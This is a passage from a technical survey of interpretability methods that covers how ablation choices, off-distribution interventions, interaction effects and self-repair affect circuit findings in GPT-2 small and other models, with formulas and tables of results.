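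The ablation therefore partly defines the task. If the reference prompts should all be completed with a name, their means preserve whatever makes the model produce a name, and the circuit need not include it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoid this by taking means over their whole training distribution of Python code, and they ablate individual neurons and channels at all token positions. In one of their tasks, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in each matched pair use the same variable name, so resampling within the pair would never disturb the part of the model that copies the name. In early experiments, they found that resampling within pairs made it easier to get good scores but produced less satisfying circuits.

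*MIB*, the later benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, makes scores for different circuits easier to compare by providing a shared procedure, but researchers still have to decide which version of the task they should study.

### States that the model never reaches by itself

All these experiments use an altered run as evidence about a normal one, but the alteration may put the model in a state that no prompt could produce. Replacing many parts at once makes this more likely, because values that could each occur in a normal run may not be able to occur together.

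Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use simple geometry to show that combining parts of natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose all natural activations of one class lie in a disc of radius $r$. Measured from its centre, $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives $(r, r)$, which is $1.41r$ from the centre and outside the disc. With enough such swaps, some combination falls outside every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common methods on real models, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. In each case, the altered activations differed from the natural ones more than the natural ones differed among themselves.

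Such a departure can be harmless. If later layers ignore the direction in which an activation has moved, the output is the same as before. Grant and colleagues worry more about hidden pathways, which are inactive in normal use but affect the output after an intervention. They give an example with four inputs and three units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$

$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

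ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the network answers "A" if the three units sum to more than zero. The natural A states are $(1,0,1,0)$, which activates $u_1$, and $(0,1,1,0)$, which activates $u_2$. The natural B states, $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, activate none of the units. None of the four natural states activates $u_3$.

A researcher who wants to turn B into A might add the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding this to the first B state gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. Then $u_1$ and $u_2$ are zero, $u_3$ is 0.5, and the network answers "A", as predicted, but only through $u_3$, which plays no part in recognising A. The second B state also becomes A, this time through $u_1$, so a researcher who checks only the answers won't notice the problem.

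An intervention can also look harmless in the contexts tested but change the answer in others. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, C, and a context signal. The signal normally had to reach 1 to produce C, but after the intervention 0.75 was enough.

Their remedy applies to interventions that a researcher trains. Distributed alignment search learns which directions in an activation carry a proposed variable, then swaps the activity along them between two runs. Training normally rewards only the expected change in behaviour. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for landing far from natural activations:

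$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\mathrm{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\mathrm{CL}}).$$

The penalty discourages the altered activation $\hat h$ from moving away from $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$, the average of natural activations in which the variables already have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty brought the altered activations closer to the natural ones without reducing the interventions' success rate. On artificial data, a version applied only to the relevant directions reduced the distance between the altered and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes that had not appeared in training. The researchers caution that smaller departures don't guarantee the absence of hidden pathways, and that the penalty treats harmless and harmful departures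 alike. It also doesn't help with zero or mean ablation, which have no learned directions to adjust.

### Whether artefacts make a circuit look better

Gao and colleagues reply to the objection that unnatural values outside a circuit do no harm if the circuit doesn't depend on those parts. If it does depend on them, pushing the model outside its plausible range should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so a circuit that still works has passed a harder test than it needed to.

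Li and Janson's results fit this. For indirect object identification, the best circuits they found with 1,000 connections had 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Much of the loss under the usual methods was therefore avoidable. But we can't conclude from these figures that artefacts rarely help, because the fitting procedure selects constants that reduce the loss. If some value happened to restore the behaviour through a hidden pathway, the procedure would tend to select it.

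The artefact can also confirm a false account, as in the example from Grant and colleagues, although they built that network to make the point and don't estimate how often trained models behave like it. The reply assumes that damage lowers the score, but a logit difference can also be too high. In a less contrived case, the indirect object circuit scored nearly 150%.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication of Gao and colleagues' work, presents evidence that their circuits perform the tasks without reflecting the model's real computation. In the replication, zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss. Zero may be the more natural replacement, rather than an arbitrary value that makes circuits seem better, because Gao and colleagues' models set about three-quarters of the activations at each location to zero in normal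 use. If the replicated models share that design, larger circuits under mean ablation are to be expected.

The reply holds at best for tests of whether a circuit is sufficient. When a researcher ablates the circuit to show that the model needs it, damage from an unnatural state counts as evidence for the circuit. Gao and colleagues ran this test too, and performance collapsed when they ablated the few nodes in their circuits. Such a test needs a matched random control, and also a second replacement value to show how much of the collapse depends on using the mean.

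## Why joint effects differ from the sum of single effects

Ablating GPT-2 small's MLPs together has a far larger effect than their single ablations suggest. Two toy networks show how a joint effect can differ from the sum of single effects. Each has two parts, A and B, and scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails. The first network needs only one of its parts, so removing either one alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it from 1 to 0. The second network needs both parts, so removing either one already lowers the score to 0, and removing the other as well can't lower it further.

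The interaction effect is the part of the joint effect that the sum of the single effects leaves out. If $s$ is the drop in score after an ablation,

$$I_{AB} = s_{AB} - s_A - s_B.$$

This gives $1 - 0 - 0 = +1$ for the first network and $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ for the second. The interaction also equals the change in A's effect when B is removed. It is positive in the first network, where A becomes essential, and negative in the second, where A no longer matters.

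Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the two arrangements OR gates and AND gates, and add a third, the ADDER gate, in which the contributions sum. They point out that noising, which most circuit-finding methods use, can't recover a complete OR gate. A search that discards every part it can remove without harm will drop A and then keep B, so it finds only half of the mechanism. Denoising can't recover a complete AND gate. If both parts start with counterfactual values, restoring either part of an OR gate restores the output, but restoring only one part of an AND gate does nothing.

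Interactions of both signs occur in GPT-2 small. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) used prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. Their score was the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The joint drop exceeds the sum of the single drops by 0.216, about a fifth of the joint effect. This positive interaction means the two MLPs are partly redundant. MLPs 0 and 1 had a negative interaction of −0.286. MLP 1 relies on MLP 0's output, so ablating MLP 0 already disrupts some of what MLP 1 does.

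The size of an interaction also depends on which score is used. Suppose the logit difference is 3 and A and B each contribute 2. Removing either one leaves a difference of 1 and removing both leaves −1, so the effects on the logit difference add up exactly. But the answer is still right after either single removal and wrong after both, so A and B look fully redundant when measured by accuracy.

### Interactions of every order

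With more than two parts, every subset can have an interaction of its own. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a set $S$ is

$$s_S = \sum_{i \in S} s_i + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq S \\ |T| \ge 2}} I_T, \qquad I_T = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, s_R.$$

The first sum contains the single effects. Each $I_T$ is what remains of the joint effect of $T$ after subtracting the single effects of its members and the interactions of all its smaller subsets. For three parts,

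$$I_{ABC} = s_{ABC} - s_{AB} - s_{AC} - s_{BC} + s_A + s_B + s_C.$$

This is an identity, so it holds for any network and any score. It doesn't determine the size of the interactions, which can be large at any order. If any one of three parts is enough to sustain the behaviour, removing one or two of them has no effect, while removing all three lowers the score by 1. That entire drop is a third-order interaction of +1, and a researcher who tested only single parts and pairs would conclude that none of the parts mattered.

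The signs of interactions also become harder to interpret at higher orders. In a network that needs all three parts, every effect is 1, each pairwise interaction is −1, and the third-order interaction is $1 - 3 + 3 = +1$, the same as for three redundant parts. High-order terms are also hard to measure. *SPEX* (2025), which describes a method for finding interactions among a model's inputs, warns that such terms can amplify small noisy variations in the output. A tenth-order term adds and subtracts 1,024 measurements. If the measurement errors are independent and equal in size, the term's error is 32 times that of a single measurement.

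### The interaction inside a single ablation

Even the effect of ablating one head depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues separate this dependence using causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause among the routes by which it reaches the outcome. Let $Y(x, m)$ be the score when the model runs on input $x$ and one component has activity $m$. An unprimed letter stands for the clean input and a primed one for the counterfactual. Then

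$$\text{NIE} = Y(x, m) - Y(x, m'), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(x', m) - Y(x', m'),$$

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}.$$

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the damage from noising a component, and the pure indirect effect (PIE) is the gain from denoising it. Their difference, INT, measures how much the component's effect depends on information that bypasses it. In a transformer, the residual stream carries such information past every component.

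They measured these quantities for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The counterfactual prompt in each pair used the same template with three different names, so no name was repeated. Three heads illustrate the range, in units of logit difference:

| Head | Role | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
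| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

Restoring head 9.9 in the counterfactual run raises the logit difference by almost 2.6, but removing it from the clean run lowers it by only 0.3, because the rest of the model, including some of the backup heads, still gives the right name the higher logit. Head 5.5 has almost no effect when restored alone, since its signal is useful only if other heads are active too, but removing it from the clean run lowers the logit difference more than removing 9.9 does.

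INT has the opposite sign to $I_{AB}$ because the two subtract in opposite orders. INT is the component's effect when the rest of the model is clean minus its effect when the rest is counterfactual. Redundancy between two parts therefore gives a positive $I_{AB}$, while head 9.9, which overlaps with the rest of the model, has a negative INT.

Neither PIE nor NIE ranks the heads reliably. The name mover heads 9.9 and 9.6 rank first and second of the 144 heads by PIE, but twelfth and 142nd by NIE. All nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads in the published circuit are in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, 5.5, is in the top 26 by PIE, in nineteenth place.

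### Distance and curvature

The size of INT depends on how far the intervention moves the model and on how nonlinear the later layers are. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the clean and counterfactual prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar H\, \delta_B,$$

where $\bar H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the score over the region between the four runs. Second derivatives measure curvature, meaning how fast the effect of one change varies as the other is made.

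In one dimension, suppose that later layers receive the sum of the component's output $m$ and the bypass $b$ and compute $(m+b)^2 = m^2 + b^2 + 2mb$. Only the $2mb$ term can produce an interaction, because the other two terms involve one source each. If both sources change from 1 to 0, INT is 2. If only the component's change is half as large, INT is 1, and if both changes are half as large, it is 0.5. If later layers computed $3m + 3b$ instead, there would be no curvature, and INT would be zero however large the changes were. INT is zero whenever the score is the sum of a function of the component's change and a function of the bypass's change. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activity of six heads in GPT-2 small from its clean value to its counterfactual one, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

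The NIE and PIE rankings should therefore agree when the prompts are similar, and they do. When the counterfactual changed one word from singular to plural, the rank correlation across GPT-2 small's heads was 0.996. For indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three different names, and 0.15 for the same three-name counterfactual in GPT-2 medium. On the task with years, it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. These correlations give the many heads with almost no effect as much weight as the few important ones, so they may exaggerate the disagreement that matters in practice. But heads 9.9 and 9.6 also moved a lot, so the disagreement isn't confined to unimportant heads.

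Using very similar prompts avoids the problem but can hide part of the mechanism. Swapping the two names still leaves one of them repeated, so intervening on the heads that signal a repetition changes little. All four induction heads then drop out of the top 26 in the NIE ranking, including head 5.5, which ranked second with three different names.

The problem is also hard to see in compiled toy models, for a different reason. Tracr stores each variable of a program in its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. The effects of a component and its bypass therefore usually add. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no INT above 0.00001 for any component and pair of inputs. A method for finding circuits can recover these programs perfectly without handling interactions, so its success on them is weak evidence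 that it will work on a trained language model.

### Ablating a circuit and everything around it

Vaidvanathan and colleagues used the same 1,000 prompt pairs to test whole groups of heads. They replaced the chosen heads' activity at every token position with the activity of those heads on the counterfactual prompt.

| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
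| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the two groups had independent effects, ablating all the heads would lower the logit difference by $4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19$. The actual drop is 3.68, so the interaction between the groups is

$$3.68 - 4.75 - 1.44 = -2.51.$$

Vaidvanathan and colleagues report −2.52, calculated from unrounded figures. Ablating every head does less damage than ablating only the circuit. This held for 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain it.

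Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so these heads help. Once the circuit is ablated, ablating them too raises the logit difference by about 1.1, so without the circuit they push the model towards the wrong name. If the untouched model scored close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, ablating the circuit would leave it at about −1.2, a clear preference for "John". Ablating all the heads would leave it near zero, with no real preference. The 4.75 drop from ablating the circuit therefore includes both the loss of the circuit's contribution and the harm the other heads do without it.

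This interaction has the same sign as in the toy network that needs both parts, but the groups are not related in that way, because in the toy network the second removal has no effect. The sign of an interaction between two heads must also be interpreted together with their single effects. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head had negative interactions, as expected when one head passes information to another. But all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover had positive interactions, even though these heads aren't redundant. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.21, and ablating negative name mover 10.7 raises it by 1.25. These effects almost cancel when added, but ablating both heads lowers the logit difference by about 0.6. Once 8.6 is ablated, 10.7 reduces the logit difference by only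 half as much, so removing 10.7 raises it less.

### Averaging over many lesions

Researchers can't measure all these interactions. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have $2^{26}$ subsets, or about 67 million. Testing each on 1,000 prompts would take 78 days at 10,000 prompts a second, and all 144 heads in the model have more than $10^{43}$ subsets. The 325 pairs among the 26 heads are easy to test, but pairwise tests would miss three redundant heads, because removing any two leaves the third to do the same job.

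One response is to sample combinations and average. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the effect of removing everything among the individual parts. Imagine removing the parts one at a time in a random order. A part's Shapley value is the average drop in score at the moment of its removal, over all possible orders. In the toy network where either part is enough, the first removal costs 0 and the second costs 1, so each part gets 0.5. In the network that needs both, the first removal costs 1 and the second costs 0, so each part again gets 0.5. In terms of the decomposition, the value is

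$$\phi_i = s_i + \sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T| \ge 2}} \frac{I_T}{|T|},$$

which means that each part gets its single effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. The values always add up to the total effect. They also can't distinguish the two toy networks, so a researcher who wants to know whether parts are redundant or depend on each other still has to measure the interactions.

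Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested this approach on a small network that they had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play. They first removed (lesioned) its neurons and connections one at a time, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. In the single lesions, removing neuron 0 did almost no harm, but removing only its connection to itself did more harm than removing any other connection.

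A small inhibitory mechanism explains this result. Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Input neuron −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player freezes. Removing the input from −4 as well restores the score, because nothing then excites neuron 0. Removing neuron 0 does no harm because it removes both connections. Neuroscientists call this pattern the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion repairs the damage done by the first. In the notation used here, the two connections have a strongly negative interaction. Fakhar and Hilgetag use the opposite sign in their pairwise measure and call the interaction synergy.

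The Shapley values ranked neuron 0 first and gave the input from −4 a large negative value. These results led the researchers to the mechanism, which the single lesions had not revealed. But the intact network plays just as well without neuron 0, so the high rank doesn't mean that the network needs it. A Shapley value averages over many damaged networks, most of which never occur in use. Fakhar and Hilgetag say that it shows how much an element contributes, not what it computes.

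Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the language model Mixtral-8x7B in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*. Each of the model's 32 layers has eight alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. The researchers ranked all 256 experts by their contribution to simple arithmetic, then removed groups of them and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which it normally scores about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one, and removing the top 40 lowered it to zero. The ranking therefore carried over from simple arithmetic to word problems. However, removing just the five lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 4% on average, so not all the low-ranked experts were useless.

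Calculating only some of the interactions takes less computation. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) keeps the single and pairwise terms for the 12 heads in a GPT-2 layer and prunes the heads with the lowest totals. It argues that this is enough where higher-order interactions are weak or mostly redundant. But redundancy is a doubtful reason to leave out the higher-order terms. If any one of three parts is enough to preserve the behaviour, each should get a Shapley value of one third. Without the three-way term, each gets zero, and pruning by these totals could remove all three.

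### Predicting the result of a joint ablation

Random lesions can also be used to learn to predict the effects of new ones. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) zeroed a random 5% of the 22,720 filters in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and recorded the correct label's logit minus the highest incorrect one. They repeated this with 100,000 random sets and fitted a linear regression with one coefficient per filter. To predict the result for a new set, they add up the coefficients of the filters left intact, plus a constant.

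On sets of filters not used to fit the regression, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured results, compared with 0.34 for the sum of single-ablation effects. Both predictions are sums, so the improvement comes from how the researchers estimated the terms. Each regression coefficient reflects a filter's effect when about 5% of the others are also ablated, so it includes some of the filter's interactions. In a smaller classifier, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share of ablated filters rose from the 10% used in fitting to 15%. The coefficients also help in choosing what to ablate. Shah and colleagues used them to find eight filters in ResNet-50 whose removal lowered accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy.

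Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, used the same regression to find the heads that carry information from an image to the text. Ablating heads one at a time revealed little, because in 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. When they ablated heads jointly, the linear regression explained on average more than 77% of the variance in the logit in each of ten models.

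A linear fit this good does not prove that the heads contribute independently. In the toy networks, if one removes each part at random half the time, the best linear fit gives both parts a coefficient of 0.5 and explains two-thirds of the variance, whether the network needs both parts or only one. Kim and colleagues' other results do point to redundancy. They had to ablate many more heads to remove 80% of the effect than they had to keep to preserve 80% of it, and the gap was wider in larger models.

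The share of parts removed in each run also limits what a regression can detect. If each run removes half the parts, three redundant parts are all missing in one run out of eight. If each run removes 5%, this happens in about a dozen of 100,000 runs, too few to affect the coefficients much. Removing more parts makes redundancy easier to find but pushes the network further from any state it reaches in normal use.

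A model that predicts the effects of lesions can include interactions. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fit a collection of small decision trees to the outputs from random removals, then extract the strongest interactions from the trees. This is feasible because when a group interacts strongly, smaller groups within it tend to as well. When they removed words and image patches from models' inputs, more than 80% of the subsets formed by dropping one member from a strong interaction were also among the strongest. They also applied the method to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU questions, where it let them prune more heads than a purely additive model did. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers.

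## Self-repair after ablation

A behaviour can survive an ablation because the ablated part was idle or because other parts made up for the loss. Wang and colleagues found such compensation in GPT-2 small. When they ablated all three known name movers at once to check for any they had missed, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had the largest direct effect in favour of the right name. Researchers call it self-repair when a behaviour partly survives an ablation because the contributions of other components change. Single ablations then understate the importance of both the ablated head, because others compensate for its loss, and the compensating heads, because they do little while it is intact.

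### Early findings

After ablating the name movers, Wang and colleagues repeated their search for heads that affect the output directly. They took the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Four of these heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one mostly copies the first mention of the subject, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training method that switches off random activations so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

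McGrath and colleagues (2023) observed compensation between whole layers of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. They also found late MLPs that lower the score of the model's top token. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of self-repair to normalisation. If an ablation shrinks the residual stream, the rescaling before the logits amplifies what remains. They traced another part to a small number of late neurons that counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is ablated. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, which surveys this work, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

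### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups by measuring which heads matter more once a known set of heads is gone. The researcher has to supply this primary set, for example the three name movers. The method then has five steps:

1. Run the untouched model and record its logits.
2. Ablate one candidate head and record how the logits change.
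3. Ablate the whole primary set instead, and record the logits as a new baseline.
4. Ablate the candidate together with the primary set, and record how the logits change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

After repeating steps 2, 4 and 5 for every candidate, the researcher ranks the heads by the result. If $z_A$ stands for the logits after ablating the set $A$, and $z_0$ for the untouched logits, the score of head $u$ for primary set $S$ is

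$$\text{growth}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}).$$

The size $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability. It can be computed without a correct answer. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither $\mathcal{E}$ nor the probabilities. For small changes, half of $\mathcal{E}$ is approximately the KL divergence.

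The method scores each head by how much its effect on the logits changes when the primary heads are ablated. A head that has a large effect only after the ablation therefore scores high, while one that matters equally before and after scores zero, however important it is. This change equals the sum of the head's interactions, of every order, with the primary heads, so the method captures them all without testing every subset.

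Measurements on the intact model can miss a backup. For example, suppose the output is $q + (1-q)b$, where $q$ is 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal, and $b$ is the backup's activity. When $q = 1$, changing $b$ does nothing and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, so the backup looks like a head with no influence on the output. After the primary set is removed, $q = 0$ and the output is $b$.

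Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with indirect object prompts, using zero ablation. Without ablation, the model's average logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone lowers the logit difference by about 0.3, but removing both lowers it by 1.30. The interaction between the groups is therefore $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$, more than half of the joint effect. About half of the logit difference remains with both groups removed, so other parts of the model also support the behaviour.

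They then ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set and checked where the eight published backups fell. They scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best method that estimates each head's effect in the intact model scored 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effect, scored 0.758, so the subtraction improves the ranking considerably.

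The score of 0.941 overstates how well the method ranks the top of the list, which is the part a researcher would use. Only four of the eight published backups were among the top eight heads. Two other signals from the intact model did about as well. Correlating the size of each head's output with that of the name movers gave 0.93, and measuring how strongly each head attends to the right name gave 0.96, although the second requires knowing what name movers do. The test is also somewhat circular because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name movers, which favours a method that does the same. To avoid this, Gong and colleagues built a second reference set of five weak, name-copying heads from measurements on the intact model alone, and their method scored 0.983 on it.

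The growth of the backup heads depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage the ablation does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, lost logit difference and overall change in the output. With these as the primary set, the average ROC-AUC was 0.40, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The growth also doesn't come mainly from normalisation. When the researchers fixed the normalisation scale at its value in the untouched run, the backups kept 81% of their growth, and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983.

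A high rank doesn't prove that a head repairs anything, so Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the eight published backup heads at their outputs from the unablated run to stop them responding. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90, while freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a large spread between runs. These experiments are better evidence than the ranking because they block the response.

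The evidence from other models is weaker, since none of them has a documented set of backups. Gong and colleagues tested eight models from six families on repeated random sequences, where induction heads predict the next token. In each model they removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten further heads. Choosing the ten by conditional co-ablation lowered the log-probability of the right token 1.9 to 22.5 times as much as choosing them at random. This ratio averaged 6.7 across model families, compared with 6.9 when the ten were chosen by a gradient-based score computed on the intact model. The method can find heads that matter jointly in other models, but these tests show no clear advantage over existing methods. Its score also predicts the repair by individual heads poorly. Across four kinds of primary set in GPT-2 small, its rank correlation with the repair measured by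 freezing single heads averaged only 0.12.

### Treating an ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that compensating parts respond to another part's signal all the time, in a fixed proportion, rather than switching on when that part fails. An ablation only makes this response visible. For example, the copy-suppression head 10.7 lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict, so it subtracts less when the name movers push less strongly for "Mary". Comparing only the intact and ablated models makes this look like compensation, although 10.7 follows the same rule in both.

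Two states can't show whether a part responds gradually or only after the signal has fallen below some threshold. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* therefore varies the signal continuously. Take a pair of prompts with opposite answers, and let $a$ be the activity of an important upstream part, the core, on the clean prompt and $a'$ its activity on the other. The experimenter sets the core to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}.$$

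The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the untouched model. At 0, the core's value is halfway between its values on the two prompts and favours neither answer. At −1, the core has its value from the other prompt.

Every ordinary ablation falls somewhere on this scale. If $a = 3$ and $a' = 1$, replacing the activity with 2 gives a dose of 0, but replacing it with zero gives −2, which overshoots the opposite answer. If $a = 2.2$ and $a' = 1.8$, zero ablation gives −10. The same ablation can give very different doses on different prompts. Mean ablation is neutral on average when the reference prompts are balanced, but for name mover 9.6 it put 40% of the prompt pairs outside the range from −1 to 1.

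At each dose, the experimenter measures the contribution of a later part $r$. This is the drop in the score when $r$ takes the value it has on the opposite prompt, where the core receives the mirrored dose. The paper proposes that the contribution follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution at the neutral dose, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the core's signal affects the answer through $r$. The paper calls a part with a negative slope a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A part with a positive slope is a relay.

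In the main tests, four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons formed the core and carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The candidates were neurons and other weight directions that raise or lower the scores of words related to truth or falsehood. Of the 81 candidates that the core could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B on true statements, $\text{own}_r$ was −0.33 and the slope was −0.73. The line therefore gives a contribution of −1.06 in the untouched model, −0.33 at the neutral dose and +0.40 at full reversal. An ablation at the neutral dose would raise this neuron's contribution by 0.73, which would look like compensation even though the neuron was only opposing the verdict less strongly.

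The count of 68 shows only that most candidates respond to the core, not that they respond linearly. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91% of the variation at ½ and −½, depending on the model. A quadratic curve predicted those points better, though the curvature was small. Beyond −1 the responses level off and the law fails. The experiments also cover only one kind of question, read at one token, and all the candidates had a recognisable connection to truth or falsehood. The ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different among other parts.

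The paper then tested GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and pairs of prompts in which the two names are swapped. Seven of the ten heads it tested in later layers followed the law, all of them as counterweights. Of Wang and colleagues' eight backups, only four were among these seven. Two others had slopes too close to zero to distinguish from no response, and the intervention can't reach the last two, 9.0 and 9.7, because they are in the same layer as the core. The result also depends partly on including the untouched run in the fit. Without it, two of the seven heads no longer followed the law, and one head that comes before the core did.

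### The dispute over the backup heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used their three-name counterfactual prompts to measure how much each head's effect on the logit difference changes after the name movers are ablated. Their results are close to those in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, even though the counterfactuals and cores differed.

| Head | Published role | Change in effect without the name movers | Slope $\gamma$ |
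|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | +1.52 | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | Backup, resembles a name mover | +0.10 | −0.012 (unclear) |
| 11.9 | Backup | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup, resembles a name mover | 0.02 or less either way | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | Backup, resembles a name mover | 0.02 or less either way | −0.004 (unclear) |
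| 9.0 | Backup, resembles a name mover | 0.02 or less either way | Not reachable |

Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers barely change when the name movers are ablated. Among the backups, head 11.2 changes the most, from hurting the task in the intact model to helping after the ablation. Head 10.7 changes far more than any backup in both columns.

Differences in selection and measurement explain most of the disagreement about which heads are backups. Wang and colleagues chose heads with a large direct effect after the ablation, without requiring that the effect had grown, so a head that already helped a little and didn't change could qualify. Head 9.0 could hardly have responded to the ablation, because it runs in parallel with 9.6 and 9.9 and before name mover 10.0, so ablating those three can't change its input. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead measured each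 head's total effect on the logit difference, including its effect through later heads. Gong and colleagues measured growth, but over the whole vocabulary. Less than 1% of the effect they measured for each backup lay along the difference between the two names, so a head can rank high on their list without doing much more to separate "Mary" from "John".

The replacement value seems to matter less for the ranking. Gong and colleagues' ROC-AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 whether they used zeros, means, resampled activations or random values. The choice of value may still affect the measured size of each head's response, which could explain some of the differences in the table.

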